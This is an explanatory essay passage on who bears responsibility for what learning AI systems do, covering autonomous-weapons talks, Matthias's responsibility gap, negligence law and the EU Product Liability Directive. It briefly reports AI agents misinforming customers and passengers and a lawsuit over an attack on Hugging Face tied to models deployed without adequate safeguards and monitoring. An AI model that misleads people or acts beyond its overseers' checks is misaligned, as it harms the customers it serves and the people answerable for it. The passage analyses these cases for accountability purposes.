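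China has objected to learning itself, though perhaps only in weapons that also have other characteristics. In 2022 it told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that unacceptable weapons have five characteristics, which it had first listed in 2018. One is evolution, in which the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its capabilities in ways "exceeding human expectations". The others are lethality, the absence of human control throughout, the impossibility of stopping the weapon, and indiscriminate effects. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, a learning weapon that an operator could switch off would be acceptable.

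The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Their mandate, which runs to the end of 2026, is to draft elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether it should be binding. Even if states agreed on all the elements, they would still have to negotiate a treaty.

### Who answers for what a machine has learned?

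These rules say who must assess, monitor or retest a system, but harm may occur even when everyone has followed them. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly answer for what a machine does. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
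2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its makers and operators can't fully predict or control what it will do later.
3. For some of the machine's acts, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society will not give up such machines, because they are too useful.
5. Society therefore faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

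The argument also assumes that the machine can't be held responsible for its actions. In the kettle case, the programmer never wrote a rule about cracked lids, the vendor never saw the three conversations, and the shop's manager had not read note 118, so none of them decided that the agent should give that refund.

The usual reply is that although nobody controlled the individual act, whoever decided to let the agent learn and act without a check is still responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to stop in time, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. The kitchen shop likewise had a review setting and left it on automatic. It could have predicted that the agent would sometimes learn a bad lesson, though not note 118 in particular.

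*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law is concerned more with whether somebody could foresee the kind of harm than with exactly how it happened. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer can't use it as an excuse. The paper cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which a chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The case doesn't show that the chatbot had learned anything while in use, but such learning would not have improved the airline's excuse.

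How much care a deployer owes depends partly on what a precaution costs. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this in 1947 as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it, and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose that reviewing one note costs the shop 1 euro, and that one unreviewed note in 200 leads the agent to give customers false information about their rights. If each bad note costs 42 customers 35 euros each, the expected loss is 1/200 × 42 × 35 = 7.35 euros per note. Skipping a 1-euro review would be careless, provided that the review catches most of the bad notes.

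Blycha and colleagues report that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026 over incidents that included the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegation is about the company's decisions on safeguards, so California doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI chose the attack.

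The reply has limits, though. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for the failures of human agents and machines isn't absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. A deployer who reviewed every note and tested every update may still face a harm nobody could reasonably have expected. The developer also knows how the model tends to fail and the shop knows how it uses the agent, but neither may know how the model will fail in that use. If the vendor hid the memory setting or described automatic updates as safe, the vendor bears much of the responsibility for the choice.

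Assigning a person to oversee the system doesn't necessarily solve this. Nannini and colleagues cite a warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures she could not realistically have prevented. A clerk with two seconds to review each refund would be in that position. If the argument from choice is right, responsibility lies with whoever decided that two seconds were enough.

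The law can also make someone pay for harm without finding anyone at fault. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release when they judge whether it is defective. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not the kitchen shop's losses on refunds.

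Such a rule lets an injured person get compensation from the manufacturer, but having to pay doesn't mean the manufacturer deserves blame. Matthias may therefore still be right that there is a responsibility gap when harm occurs after everyone has taken proper care. A system whose learning nobody checks is a poor example of that gap, because somebody chose to leave out the check.
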